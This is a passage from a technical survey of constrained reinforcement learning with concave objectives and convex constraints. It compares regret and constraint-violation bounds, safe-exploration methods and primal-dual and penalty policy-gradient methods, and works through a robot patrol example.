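This bound again comes from summing the players' regrets. The policy player's regret is at most ε₀, the second term is the average regret of gradient descent when λ starts at zero, and the remaining terms come from estimation errors. If the set is not a cone, B + κ replaces B and the whole bound is multiplied by 1 + δ. Adding κ to B/(1 − γ) instead would be enough, since the extra coordinate totals only κ.

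The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because the measurements are discounted totals. Converting them to shares of time multiplies everything by 1 − γ. If each measurement vector has length at most 1, the second term is then about 1/√T, which falls to 0.01 after 10,000 rounds. More rounds do not reduce ε₀ or ε₁, so a learner that consistently falls short of the best policy by some margin can leave the mixture outside C by up to the same margin.

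If the designer only wants to satisfy the constraints, the learner doesn't need to find the best policy. Any policy in C earns a total reward of at least 0 for every λ in the polar cone, so the learner can stop once its policy's reward reaches roughly 0. If no policy can reach 0 for some λ, the half-space for that λ separates C from everything the agent can achieve, and the algorithm reports that the problem is infeasible. With a neural network, a failed search may only mean that training got stuck, so Miryoosefi and colleagues call such a problem "empirically infeasible".

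The algorithm saves further time by storing every trained policy with its estimated measurements. Since the reward is linear in the measurements, it can check immediately whether a stored policy is good enough for a new λ. If none is, training starts from the best stored policy. A binary search for the highest reward that the constraints allow uses the same stored policies at every step.

### The Mars rover

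The experiment compares ApproPO with RCPO, an earlier method that adjusts one multiplier for each constraint while training the policy. RCPO maximises reward under separate limits on individual measurements, so it cannot enforce the limit on the distance from an even spread. Both methods use the same actor–critic learner and settings, and the researchers tuned one learning rate for each. A random action replaces the rover's chosen action 5% of the time, and an episode ends when the rover hits a rock, reaches the goal or has taken 300 steps.

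Over 25 runs, ApproPO met the safety limit and reached a reward similar to RCPO's after about 8,000 environment steps, with or without the spread constraint. With that constraint, it also met the distance limit. The maps showing wider coverage come from a single run.

This is good evidence that a curved constraint need not require many extra samples on a small task. It is weaker evidence about the trade-off with reward, because Miryoosefi and colleagues set ApproPO's reward target slightly below the level RCPO had already reached. They did not run the binary search that would have shown how much the spread constraint reduces reward.

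## Learning with unknown dynamics: regret, samples and constraint violation

ApproPO treats the learner in each round as a black box, and constraint violations had no real consequences while the simulated rover trained. A robot that learns on site has to find out where each action leads by trying it, and it can violate constraints in the real world while it learns.

Suppose the learner runs one policy per round for K rounds, with occupancy measures d¹, …, dᴷ. Its average regret is the mean of f(d*) − f(dᵏ), where d* is the best feasible occupancy measure. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses the concavity of f to show that a mixture of the K policies falls short of the optimum by at most this average. If the average regret falls like 1/√K, about 1/ε² rounds are enough to bring the mixture within ε of the optimum. Constraint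 violation is harder to summarise, because definitions differ on whether safe rounds can offset unsafe ones.

### Three measures of violation

Let d̄ be the average of d¹, …, dᴷ, and let the constraint be g(d) ≤ 0 with g convex. Guarantees in the literature bound one of three quantities:

- V₁ = max(g(d̄), 0), the violation by the averaged occupancy measure;
- V₂ = max((1/K) Σ g(dᵏ), 0), the average of the signed violations, set to zero if it is negative;
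- V₃ = (1/K) Σ max(g(dᵏ), 0), the average of the positive parts.

We have V₁ ≤ V₂ ≤ V₃. The first inequality holds because Jensen's inequality gives g(d̄) ≤ (1/K) Σ g(dᵏ), and taking the positive part of both sides preserves the order. For the second, g(dᵏ) ≤ max(g(dᵏ), 0) for every k, so the average of g(dᵏ) is at most V₃. Since V₃ is also nonnegative, it is at least the positive part of that average, which is V₂. For a linear constraint, V₁ = V₂.

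The patrol example with an entropy floor of 1 nat shows how much they can differ. Here g(d) = 1 − H(d), which is −0.099 for the uniform split and +0.097 for the split (0.64, 0.18, 0.18).

| The robot's rounds | V₁ | V₂ | V₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (0.64, 0.18, 0.18) | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| Uniform and (0.64, 0.18, 0.18) in alternation | 0 | 0 | 0.049 |
| A whole round at site 1, then at 2, then at 3, and so on | 0 | 1 | 1 |

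In the second row, the signed average is about −0.001, so V₂ is zero even though every second round violates the floor. In the third row, every round falls one nat below the floor, yet V₁ is zero after every third round.

Only V₃ limits the share of rounds that violate the constraint by more than ε, which is at most V₃/ε. Müller and colleagues point out that driving too cautiously in one episode does not make up for crashing into a wall in the previous one. They call the sum of positive parts the strong regret and the signed sum the weak regret.

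The difference matters in practice because the usual primal-dual methods oscillate. A violation raises the multiplier until the policy becomes too conservative, the multiplier then falls, and the policy violates the constraint again. The signed errors cancel, so V₂ goes to zero, but V₃ may not. Müller and colleagues damp the oscillation by adding the policy's entropy and the squared multiplier to the Lagrangian. For linear constraints in finite processes, they prove that V₃ then goes to zero, which no earlier efficient primal-dual method had achieved with unknown transitions. In their simulations, the undamped methods kept accumulating violations.

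### Optimism, step by step

A learner that treats its early estimates as correct can settle on a poor policy. If the robot's first few attempts to reach site 3 fail by bad luck, it may estimate that the site is unreachable and never try again. Optimistic learners such as UCRL2 avoid this by planning with the most favourable plausible model. With constraints, each round has four steps.

1. The learner counts its visits to each state-action pair and the next states that followed. The proportions are its estimates of the transition probabilities.

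2. It puts an interval around each estimate, wide enough to contain the true value with high probability. In Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, the half-width after N visits is √(2 ln(2JTHS²A/δ)/N), for J objectives, T episodes of H steps, S states, A actions and failure probability δ. For a patrol with one objective and 10,000 shifts of 10 steps, take δ = 0.05. If a move at a given step of the shift has succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts, its true success probability could be anything above 0.29. After 2,500 attempts with the same success rate, it could be anything above 0.78.

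3. It chooses the best occupancy measure that is plausible, meaning that some model within the intervals and some policy would produce it. The transition probabilities and the visit frequencies are now both unknown, and the flow equations multiply them together, which would make the problem non-convex. The remedy is to use the flow θ(s, a, s′) as the variable, the frequency of being in s, taking a and landing in s′. The interval around P̂(s′ | s, a) then becomes

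|θ(s, a, s′) − P̂(s′ | s, a) d(s, a)| ≤ w(s, a) d(s, a),

where w is the half-width and d(s, a) is the sum of θ(s, a, s′) over s′. This is linear in θ, so the plausible occupancy measures form a polytope. Maximising a concave f over it, subject to g(d) ≤ 0, is a convex program.

4. It recovers a policy from the solution, runs it for one round and updates the counts.

Suppose the true model lies within the intervals. Then d* is among the candidates, so the plan d̂ᵏ has a value of at least f(d*). The robot can fall short only because its true occupancy measure dᵏ differs from the plan. If f and g change by at most L times the L1 distance, then

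f(d*) − f(dᵏ) ≤ L‖dᵏ − d̂ᵏ‖₁ and g(dᵏ) ≤ L‖dᵏ − d̂ᵏ‖₁.

A plan can be very inaccurate only if it relies on state-action pairs with few visits, and running it adds visits to those pairs. Standard counting arguments show that the distances sum to order √K over K rounds. The right-hand side is never negative, so it also bounds the positive part of g(dᵏ). An optimistic planner therefore bounds V₃, the strictest of the three measures, at a rate of 1/√K.

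### Bounds for learning in episodes

Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, were among the first to prove such bounds for curved functions. Their learner maximises a concave function of the expected total reward in an episode, while keeping a convex function of several other expected totals, such as fuel used and time near people, within a limit. If each total is the time spent at one site, it equals that site's share of the shift multiplied by the shift's length, so an entropy floor fits this setting once the entropy is smoothed to have bounded slopes.

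Bonus-based methods plan with the estimated transitions and account for all the uncertainty through a bonus that shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state-action pair. For a linear problem, the planner adds the bonus to each reward and subtracts it from each cost. With a nonlinear objective or constraint, increasing a total can help or hurt, so the planner chooses each reward and cost from its confidence interval together with the occupancy measure. The resulting program multiplies these values by occupancy frequencies, but treating each product as a single variable makes it convex.

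For linear rewards and costs, both the average reward shortfall and the average violation are, with high probability, at most of order

H²·⁵ S √(A/K),

apart from logarithms and a term that falls like 1/K. This holds after every episode, not only at the end. The published conference version had a different power of H, which Brantley and colleagues later corrected. For curved functions the reward bound grows by a factor of L, and the violation bound by L times the number of totals.

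The bound is very loose. For a patrol with 10-step shifts, it is about 1,640/√K after K shifts, even ignoring the unknown constant and the logarithms. It takes 2.7 million shifts to bring this below 1, which is a tenth of the maximum reward per shift. Part of the excess is a factor of √S. Proofs of the best bounds for unconstrained problems avoid this factor by using a policy that is optimal from every state, which may not exist in constrained problems.

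For curved constraints, the theorem bounds only V₁. For linear constraints, a separate step of the proof bounds the violation in each episode by that episode's model errors, which also bounds V₃. The L1 argument above suggests that V₃ has a bound of similar order for curved constraints too.

Brantley and colleagues tested the algorithm on two small grid tasks, Mars rover and one in which the agent pushes a box without leaving it in a corner. It solved both in far fewer episodes than ApproPO and RCPO, with much less total constraint violation during learning. The constraints were linear because no benchmark with nonlinear ones existed. The results therefore show the value of deliberate exploration, but not how well the method handles nonlinear constraints.

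### One unbroken run

*Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, 2019) studies an agent that, unlike an episodic learner, is never reset. Each step produces a vector of outcomes, and the agent tries to maximize a concave function of their running average. The regret bound applies to a single run because the function is evaluated on the outcomes the agent actually collects. The process must be communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other.

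Suppose several sites each supply one kind of outcome, the agent needs all kinds equally, and travel between sites earns nothing. The difficulty is deciding how often to switch sites. With n switches in T steps and a typical journey of D steps, the agent spends about nD/T of its time travelling. Switching less often means longer stays at each site, which leave the average out of balance by about 1/n. Ignoring D, the sum of the two losses is smallest when n is about √T. Cheung proves that in some processes of this kind, no stationary policy's regret shrinks to zero, however long it runs.

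The algorithm is Frank–Wolfe with an optimistic planner. It uses the gradient of the score at the running average as the pseudo-reward, but updating the policy at every step would make the agent constantly turn back. To prevent this, the agent keeps its policy until the gradient's accumulated deviation from its value at the last plan exceeds a threshold Q, or until the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled.

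For a smooth score, the regret after T steps is of order 1/√T. For a non-smooth score, a gradient-descent version has regret of order 1/T^(1/3). Cheung gets the same rate for entropy by applying the usual smoothing, in an amount that shrinks as T grows.

A constraint enters the score as the distance from a target set. If the target is reachable and the score uses squared distance, which is smooth, the squared distance falls like 1/√T, so the distance itself falls only like 1/T^(1/4). Plain distance is not smooth, and its rate is 1/T^(1/3). That is slower than 1/√T, but it applies to the violation directly, so plain distance gives the better guarantee.

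### Buying zero violation with a tighter constraint

An optimistic planner evaluates the constraint g(d) ≤ 0 under a favourable model, so its policy tends to violate the constraint slightly in the true environment. To prevent this, the designer can plan with the tighter constraint g(d) ≤ −η for some η > 0. The original constraint then holds if learning errors add at most η to g.

The price in reward follows from convexity. Let d̃ satisfy the original constraint with slack ξ, and mix d* with d̃, giving d̃ the weight η/ξ. The mixture has g ≤ −η, and its value is at least

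f(d*) − (η/ξ)(f(d*) − f(d̃)).

Tightening the constraint by η therefore lowers the optimal value by at most η times (f(d*) − f(d̃))/ξ, the same ratio that bounds the multiplier under Slater's condition. In the patrol example, this bound is 0.022 when the floor rises from 1 to 1.01 nats. The actual decrease is about 0.0115, as the best share of site 1 drops from 0.550 to about 0.539.

Since η can shrink along with the learning error, the reward still converges at the usual rate. But η must be smaller than the slack, or the tightened problem has no solution. If the learning error is 1/√K, then with a floor of 1 nat it falls below the slack of 0.099 after about 100 rounds. A floor of 1.09 nats reduces the slack to about 0.009, and the error takes about 13,500 rounds to fall below that.

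"Zero violation" has more than one meaning. In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021), it means that the policy the algorithm finally returns satisfies every constraint. The method requires a generative model, a simulator that returns a sample next state for any state and action. With linear constraints and discounting, it needs about 1/ε² samples to find such a policy within ε of the optimum. The best earlier method with zero violation needed about 1/ε⁵. For ε = 0.1, these rates give 100 and 100,000 samples, before constants.

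Brantley and colleagues guarantee that, with high probability, the learner never exceeds a total budget over all K episodes, such as fuel for a season, though individual episodes can use more than their share. The planner works with a slightly smaller budget to allow for learning errors. A null action, which gives no reward and uses no resources, ensures that the smaller budget is feasible. The total budget must grow at least as fast as √K for the average regret to vanish.

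Two later methods achieve zero constraint violation for nonlinear functions in finite processes. Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2022) used a learned model to do this for concave utilities. According to Wolf and colleagues, their method required a strong form of Slater's condition, while the method of Bai and colleagues (2023) requires only the ordinary form. The 2023 method runs a primal-dual algorithm on the occupancy measure and uses a KL term to keep successive updates close together. Wolf and colleagues object that both methods store an explicit table of visit frequencies, so neither scales beyond small processes.

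### Keeping every round within the constraint

When constraints must hold during learning, a good final policy is not enough. Li, Shu and colleagues combine optimism about rewards with pessimism about costs. Their method requires a known policy that satisfies every constraint with slack, along with that policy's costs.

In each episode the learner proposes a policy and computes U, the highest expected cost that any plausible model gives it. If U exceeds the cap τ, the learner tosses a coin at the start. It runs the known safe policy, whose cost is c₀, with probability

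ψ = (U − τ)/(U − c₀),

and the proposed policy otherwise. The expected cost is then at most ψc₀ + (1 − ψ)U, which equals τ. For the patrol with a cap of 0.6 on site 1's share, let the uniform patrol be the safe policy. If a proposed policy might spend up to 0.8 of its time there, the robot runs the uniform patrol with probability 0.43. As the estimates improve, U falls towards the true cost and the coin favours the learner's policy more often.

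Li, Shu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every executed policy satisfies the constraints, provided the coin toss is counted as part of the policy. In 57% of such shifts, the robot in the example follows a policy whose own expected share at site 1 may be 0.8. The guarantee is much stronger than a guarantee about the average over thousands of different rounds, but it still concerns an expectation.

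The suboptimality falls as 1/√T over T episodes. Its main term grows with the inverse square of the known policy's slack, so halving the slack multiplies that term by four and the number of episodes needed by sixteen. If the learner knows the safe policy but not its cost, it first runs that policy until the measured slack clearly exceeds the sampling error. In the patrol example, with 10,000 planned shifts and δ = 0.05, this takes about 860 shifts. If the learner knows neither, it has to find a safe policy first, and the total violation stays below a bound that doesn't grow with T.

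The objective here is curved because it balances several rewards using a smooth version of the worst weighted shortfall, but the constraints are linear. Tossing a coin to choose between the proposed policy and the safe one would also work for a curved g, provided g is convex. If the proposal violates the constraint by at most U and the safe policy has slack ξ, running the safe policy with probability U/(U + ξ) is enough. This can be far more often than necessary. For example, if the proposal is to stay at site 1, the safe policy is the uniform patrol, and the entropy floor is 1 nat, the formula gives a probability of 0.91, but 0.675 is enough for the mixture's site shares to meet the floor.

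### Exploring before choosing a reward

Miryoosefi and Jin (2022) proposed a reward-free reduction for constrained problems that avoids collecting fresh samples for every new reward in the game. The learner first explores until its model predicts the value of every policy under every possible reward. It then plays the whole game on the model, without further samples.

The same data suffice for nonlinear constraints. Suppose that for every policy and every reward between −1 and 1, the model predicts the average reward to within ε. For each policy, the largest prediction error over these rewards equals the L1 distance between the predicted and true occupancy measures, so this distance is at most ε. If the constraint function g is L-Lipschitz in the L1 norm, the error in g is then at most Lε.

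Exploration of this kind ignores the constraints, so it can give a guarantee only for the final mixture, in the sense of V₁. Li, Shu and colleagues give a version that explores safely. It rewards the agent for visiting poorly known pairs, uses the same coin toss to stay within the caps, and afterwards computes a policy for any weighting of the objectives. After T exploration episodes and K planning steps, the gap is of order 1/√T + 1/√K.

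### Large state spaces

All the bounds so far grow with the number of states, so they give no guarantee for a robot whose position is continuous. *Double Duality* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the table of frequencies with the expected values of a fixed list of features, such as average speed or the share of time in each room. The objective and the constraint are convex functions of these expected values. Lagrangian and Fenchel duality turn them into an ordinary reward, which is a weighted sum of the features, and an optimistic planner chooses a policy for that reward.

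They cover two kinds of dynamics. In the first, the next state is an unknown linear function of known features plus Gaussian noise. In the second, the transition probability is an inner product of two unknown low-dimensional vectors, one for the current state and action and one for the next state. In both cases, the average regret and the violation after T episodes are of order 1/√T. The violation is again V₁, because it is measured on the averaged features. The agent deploys the average by drawing one of its T policies at the start.

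The algorithm assumes an oracle that finds the best policy over all plausible models, and this policy may be very hard to compute. The features also limit which constraints the algorithm can handle. Two distributions over a continuous floor plan can have the same expected features but different entropies, so a designer can require an even spread over a finite set of rooms but not over every point of the floor.

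*Double Duality* describes its algorithm as, to the researchers' knowledge, the first provably sample-efficient one for constrained nonlinear optimisation over visitation measures. The claim is too broad for finite processes. Brantley and colleagues had already handled convex constraints on expected totals, which can be the visit frequencies themselves, but their objective was a function of a single total reward and so did not include the entropy of the whole distribution. Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal also covered concave utilities with constraints in 2022. In 2021, Yu and colleagues studied learning with several objectives against an opponent. *Double Duality* notes that their model requires monotone functions and a constraint expressed as a distance from a convex set, so it is narrower. The claim is more plausible for large state spaces, where none of this finite-state work applies.

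*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* also treats the non-tabular setting, but without constraints. It assumes that each entry of the utility's gradient depends on only a limited number of occupancy entries. Entropy satisfies this assumption because its gradient at a state-action pair depends only on that pair's frequency.

### The bounds compared

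The table omits logarithms and factors for the size of the process. K is a number of episodes and T a number of steps.

| Result | Setting | Constraint | Reward shortfall | Violation | What the violation bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheung | One run, communicating process | Distance from a target set, as the score | No separate reward | 1/T^(1/3) | Realised average of the run (V₁ for one run) |
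| Brantley and colleagues, curved | Episodes, bounded slopes | Convex in expected totals | 1/√K | 1/√K | V₁; also V₃ if linear |
| Brantley and colleagues, budgets | Episodes, null action | Total budget proportional to K | 1/√K | 0 | Realised total, so V₂ for actual costs |
| Müller and colleagues | Episodes, Slater's condition | Linear | Goes to 0 | Goes to 0 | V₃ |
| Bai and colleagues | Simulator, discounting | Linear | ε after 1/ε² samples | 0 | Returned policy (V₁) |
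| *Double Duality* | Episodes, large state spaces, Slater's condition | Convex in expected features | 1/√K | 1/√K | V₁ |
| Li, Shu and colleagues | Episodes, known safe policy | Linear | 1/√K | 0 | Every round (V₃), including the coin toss |

No later method can improve on 1/√K in general, because estimating even one unknown probability to within ε takes about 1/ε² samples, but methods have improved in other ways. Cheung also treats budgets, with a total regret of order T^(2/3), and needs a budget of at least that order. Brantley and colleagues reduced this to √K in the easier setting with resets, and their algorithm needed far fewer samples than Cheung's in their rover test. *Double Duality* extends the curved result to large spaces at the same rate. For several objectives, Gu and colleagues bounded the expected violation by 1/√T, and Li, Shu and colleagues later improved the violation guarantee.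 None of the results in the table combines a curved constraint with zero violation in every round.

### Objectives that change between rounds

In 2024 and 2025, Moreno and colleagues studied online convex reinforcement learning, where the learner faces a new convex objective in each round, as when a patrol's priorities change from day to day. Regret compares the learner with the best single policy in hindsight. Suppose site 1 gives the reward in odd rounds and site 2 in even ones. Under the 1-nat floor, the best fixed patrol earns 0.4305 per step. A learner with zero regret matches that figure, although a robot that knew each round's reward in advance could earn 0.55.

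Wolf and colleagues class the online variants of convex reinforcement learning as unconstrained. Adding a constraint that stays the same from round to round looks manageable. Li, Shu and colleagues already use an update that suits changing rewards, because their weights on the objectives change in every episode. After each update, they project onto the plausible occupancy measures that meet the linear caps. With a convex constraint, this set would still be convex and the projection would still be a convex program. A regret proof would also have to handle changes in the set as the learner's intervals shrink.

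Constraints that change unpredictably are much harder to handle. Cheung cites a negative result of Immorlica and colleagues for an agent with a budget B and T steps, facing an opponent who chooses the rewards and costs. Even when the process has only one state, so the agent has no dynamics to learn, no algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction B²/T of the reward that the best plan in hindsight would earn. With 10,000 steps and a budget of 50, that fraction is a quarter.

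## Policy-gradient methods for parameterised policies

A table of visit frequencies is no use to a robot that sees the world through a camera and almost never sees the same image twice. The usual remedy is to let a neural network choose the actions. The network gives each action a score ψ(s, a; θ), where θ stands for all its weights, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp ψ(s, a; θ) / Σ exp ψ(s, a′; θ), summing over all actions a′.

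The learning algorithm can change only θ, so the problem becomes

maximise f(d(θ)) over θ, subject to g(d(θ)) ≤ 0.

f is still concave in d, and g is still convex in d. But θ affects d through the network, the softmax and the chain of transitions, so f(d(θ)) is generally not concave in θ, and g(d(θ)) is generally not convex. The algorithm also can't solve for d first and recover the policy afterwards, because d has too many entries, one for every state-action pair. Instead, it improves θ in small steps, which requires a gradient.

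### The gradient is an ordinary policy gradient

Let J(θ) = Σ r(s, a) d(s, a) be the expected reward for a fixed reward r. Only d depends on θ, so ∇J = Σ r(s, a) ∇d(s, a). For a general utility f, the chain rule gives

∇f(d(θ)) = Σ [∂f/∂d(s, a)] ∇d(s, a).

The two formulas agree if the algorithm sets r(s, a) to ∂f/∂d(s, a) at the current d and then holds r fixed. This r is the pseudo-reward from the game between a policy and a reward setter, used here for one small step instead of a whole round of training.

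A robot can estimate ∇J without knowing the transition probabilities. The probability of a run is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and only the action terms depend on θ. The derivative of a probability is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. Therefore

∇J = (1 − γ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) Σₖ ∇ln π(aₖ | sₖ) ], with k running from 0 to t.

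REINFORCE replaces the expectation with an average over sampled runs. For a general utility, it also counts visits in those runs and computes the pseudo-reward from the counts.

Suppose the patrol robot ignores its current site and picks the next one by a softmax over three scores. Its site shares are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), with an entropy of about 0.639, and the multiplier on the entropy floor of 1 nat is 1. The pseudo-reward is the site's reward minus ln d(s), up to a constant that doesn't affect the gradient because the shares add up to 1. This gives 1.223 at site 1 and 2.303 at each of the others, with an average of 1.439 under the current shares. The gradient is therefore 0.8 × (1.223 − 1.439), or about −0.173, for site 1's score and about 0.086 for each of the others, so a gradient step makes the robot visit site 1 less often.

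At the constrained optimum with the optimal multiplier, the pseudo-reward is the same at every site. This makes it useless as a fixed reward for training, but in a gradient method the gradient is zero there, so the robot's policy stays at the optimum.

### The variational form

The chain rule needs an estimate of d. Zhang and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2020 that avoids one, and Ying and colleagues adapt it to the Lagrangian. For a reward vector z, let J_z be the expected reward z·d(θ), and let f₊(z) be the smallest value of z·x − f(x), as in the Fenchel formula. The gradient of f(d(θ)) is the limit, as δ shrinks to zero, of the vector x that maximises

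min over z of { J_z + δ x·∇J_z − f₊(z) } − (δ/2)|x|².

The reason is that J_z + δ x·∇J_z is approximately the value of z after the parameters move from θ to θ + δx. By the Fenchel formula, the minimum over z is then approximately the utility at the new parameters, f(d(θ)) + δ x·∇f(d(θ)). Subtracting (δ/2)|x|² and maximising over x gives x = ∇f(d(θ)).

J_z is an expected reward and ∇J_z is an ordinary policy gradient, so the algorithm never has to count visits, but it must solve a small max-min problem at every step. PDPG and PGP, described below, instead use the chain rule, which needs only one evaluation of the derivative of f.

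### Why there are no bad local optima

Following a gradient normally leads only to a point where the gradient vanishes, which could be a poor local optimum. Hidden convexity rules out poor local optima under certain assumptions. Zhang and colleagues used this argument in 2020 for problems without constraints.

Let d(θ) be the occupancy measure produced by the current parameters θ, and let d* be the optimal one. The occupancy polytope is convex, so some policy produces the mixture (1 − w)d(θ) + wd*. Assume that some parameters θ′ produce this mixture, with |θ′ − θ| at most κ times the distance between d(θ) and the mixture. That distance is w times the distance between d(θ) and d*, which is at most √2, so |θ′ − θ| ≤ √2·κw.

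Since f is concave in d, moving from θ to θ′ closes at least a fraction w of the gap to the optimum. The length of the move is also proportional to w. If the gradient at θ were zero, a move of this length could increase a smooth function by at most an amount proportional to w², which is less than w times the gap when the gap is positive and w is small. So the gradient can be zero only if the gap is zero.

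The same argument gives a rate. Let the gradient change by at most ℓ times the distance moved. A gradient step of size 1/ℓ does at least as well as moving to θ′, apart from an error of at most ℓ|θ′ − θ|², so

new gap ≤ (1 − w) × old gap + 2ℓκ²w².

With the best choice of w, the gap after k steps is of order ℓκ²/k. The argument also works with constraints because g is convex in d, so the mixture that improves the objective also removes at least a fraction w of any violation.

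### Which policies meet the assumptions

Ying, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction*, state the requirements as three conditions on the map from θ to d:

- near every θ the map is one-to-one, so it has a local inverse;
- the inverse changes by at most κ times the change in d, with the same κ everywhere;
- the local inverse covers the start of the line towards d*, up to some fixed w.

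They verify the conditions when the parameters are the action probabilities themselves and every policy gives each state at least a share d₀ of the occupancy. With A actions, κ is then at most √(2(1 + A))/d₀. In the discounted patrol with γ = 0.9, each site's share is at least 1/30, so the bound on κ is about 85. The rate contains κ², for which the bound is about 7,200, so the guarantee is weak even for three sites.

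For a softmax with one free score per state and action, Ying and colleagues say that the conditions hold because they are only local. This appears to be wrong. Adding the same small number to every score in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so the map is not one-to-one near any θ. With discounting, the patrol has nine scores but its occupancy polytope has only six dimensions, and no continuous map from a nine-dimensional region into six dimensions is one-to-one. The same problem affects every network with more parameters than the polytope has dimensions.

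This flaw is repairable because the argument above only needs some nearby parameters that produce the mixture, even if others do too. A more serious problem is that scores can grow without limit. When an action's probability is close to 1, a tiny change in it requires a large change in the scores, so no single κ works everywhere. With two actions, for example, going from 0.999 to 0.9999 raises the difference between the scores by 2.3.

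Wolf and colleagues avoid both problems with an anchored softmax, which fixes one action's score at 0 in every state and keeps the others between −R and R. They prove that all three conditions hold if the agent can start in any state. Choosing R = ln(2A/ε) lets the anchored softmax match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in L1 distance. For the patrol with ε = 0.1, R is about 4.1. But the proof's lower bound on the entries of d is then about 1/218,000, and κ grows like the inverse of that bound.

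Nobody has verified the conditions for the networks used in practice. The conference version of PDPG, for example, controls a simulated agent with five actions on a plane divided into a 200 by 200 grid. Its network has two layers of 64 neurons. With the two coordinates as input, the network has fewer than 5,000 parameters, while a policy on this grid has 160,000 free action probabilities. The network therefore can't represent every policy, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The agent still learned to take whichever of two high-reward routes was closer to a demonstration, as the constraint required.

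### PDPG: adjusting a multiplier as the policy learns

The primal-dual policy gradient method (PDPG) of Ying and colleagues alternates between two updates:

θ ← θ + η_θ ∇[f(d(θ)) − μg(d(θ))],

μ ← μ + η g(d(θ)), cut off at 0 and at C.

The policy takes one gradient step on the Lagrangian, and the multiplier μ rises in proportion to the violation or falls in proportion to the slack. The upper limit on μ, C, is 1 plus the bound on the optimal multiplier from Slater's condition. For the patrol with a floor of 1 nat, C is about 7.8 if the uniform patrol is the slack policy and the maximum reward is 1. The extra 1 keeps C above the optimal multiplier, and the proof relies on this gap to bound the violation separately from the reward.

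With exact gradients, the average reward shortfall and the average signed violation after T steps are both of order T^(−1/3). The rate comes from balancing several errors. For any small mixing weight w, the hidden-convexity argument bounds the average shortfall in the Lagrangian by terms of order

1/(wT) + w + η/w.

The last term appears because the multiplier changes between steps, which changes the objective that the policy is optimising. Because the multiplier changes slowly, it also adds an error of order 1/(ηT). With w = T^(−1/3) and η = T^(−2/3), the largest of these errors is of order T^(−1/3).

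If f is strongly concave in d, its curvature cancels the middle term. The weight w can then stay constant, and η = T^(−1/2) gives errors of order T^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes a million steps at the slower rate and 10,000 at the faster one. The patrol's reward is linear in d, so only the slower rate applies, even though its constraint is curved. A robot that minimises the squared distance to an expert's occupancy measure would get the faster rate.

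The zero-violation variant tightens the constraint by a margin of order T^(−1/3), or T^(−1/2) in the strongly concave case, without changing the order of the reward shortfall. This makes the signed average violation over all steps zero, but individual policies may still violate the constraint.

### Learning from one run at a time

The exact method assumes that the algorithm can compute d(θ) and the gradient. The sample-based version, VR-PDPG, collects a single run per step and reduces the noise by reusing old estimates. Let x be the discounted visit counts from the new run, and let ρ be the probability of that run's actions under the previous policy divided by their probability under the current one. The new estimate of d is

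x + (1 − α)(old estimate − ρx).

On average, ρx equals the previous policy's occupancy measure, so the term in brackets approximates the error in the old estimate. Because x and ρx come from the same run, much of their noise cancels when the two policies are similar. With α = 1, the method uses no past estimates. VR-PDPG applies the same correction to the policy gradients.

The ratio ρ is a product over all the steps of a run, so it can grow very large. If the previous policy gives each action a probability 1% higher than the current one does, ρ is about 95 after 458 steps, which is roughly the run length required in theory for γ = 0.99 and T = 10,000. VR-PDPG therefore divides each gradient by its norm, so that every update moves θ by the same small distance.

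The errors are then of order T^(−1/4) in expectation. Reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε⁴ runs, and the length of each run grows only logarithmically with T. Strong concavity no longer improves the rate, because the steps are too small for the curvature to offset the estimation errors.

Ying and colleagues tested VR-PDPG on two gridworlds, with 8 by 8 and 20 by 20 cells. The agent had to reach a goal while keeping its occupancy measure close to that of a reference path. Over 10,000 episodes, VR-PDPG earned more reward than the version with α = 1. A version that averaged 100 runs per step instead of one used 100 times as many samples and did only slightly better. For the larger grid, the reported curves average the best 12 of 60 hyperparameter settings, so they show performance after tuning, which a designer should not expect from a first attempt.

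### PGP: a penalty instead of a multiplier

The Policy Gradient Penalty method (PGP) of Wolf and colleagues has no multiplier to update. It maximises

f(d(θ)) − β max(g(d(θ)), 0)²,

with a fixed penalty weight β. Differentiating with respect to d gives the pseudo-reward

∇f(d) − 2β max(g(d), 0) ∇g(d).

PDPG's pseudo-reward is ∇f(d) − μ∇g(d), where μ is the multiplier. PGP in effect replaces μ with 2β times the current violation, so the weight on ∇g(d) adjusts immediately instead of building up over many steps.

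The optimal penalised policy still violates any constraint that affects the solution, because the penalty weights the constraint's gradient by 2βg(d), which is zero when there is no violation. At the penalised optimum, this weight equals the multiplier μ for which the same d is optimal for the Lagrangian, so the violation is exactly μ/(2β). As β grows, μ approaches the optimal multiplier μ* of the original problem, and the violation approaches μ*/(2β).

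The patrol with a floor of 1 nat has μ* ≈ 1.118:

| Penalty weight β | Site 1's share | Leftover violation, in nats | μ*/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.756 | 0.274 | 0.559 |
| 10 | 0.597 | 0.046 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 0.556 | 0.0054 | 0.0056 |
| 1,000 | 0.551 | 0.00056 | 0.00056 |

The violation is at most μ*/(2β). Relaxing a convex constraint yields less and less extra reward, so the multiplier at the relaxed level is at most μ*.

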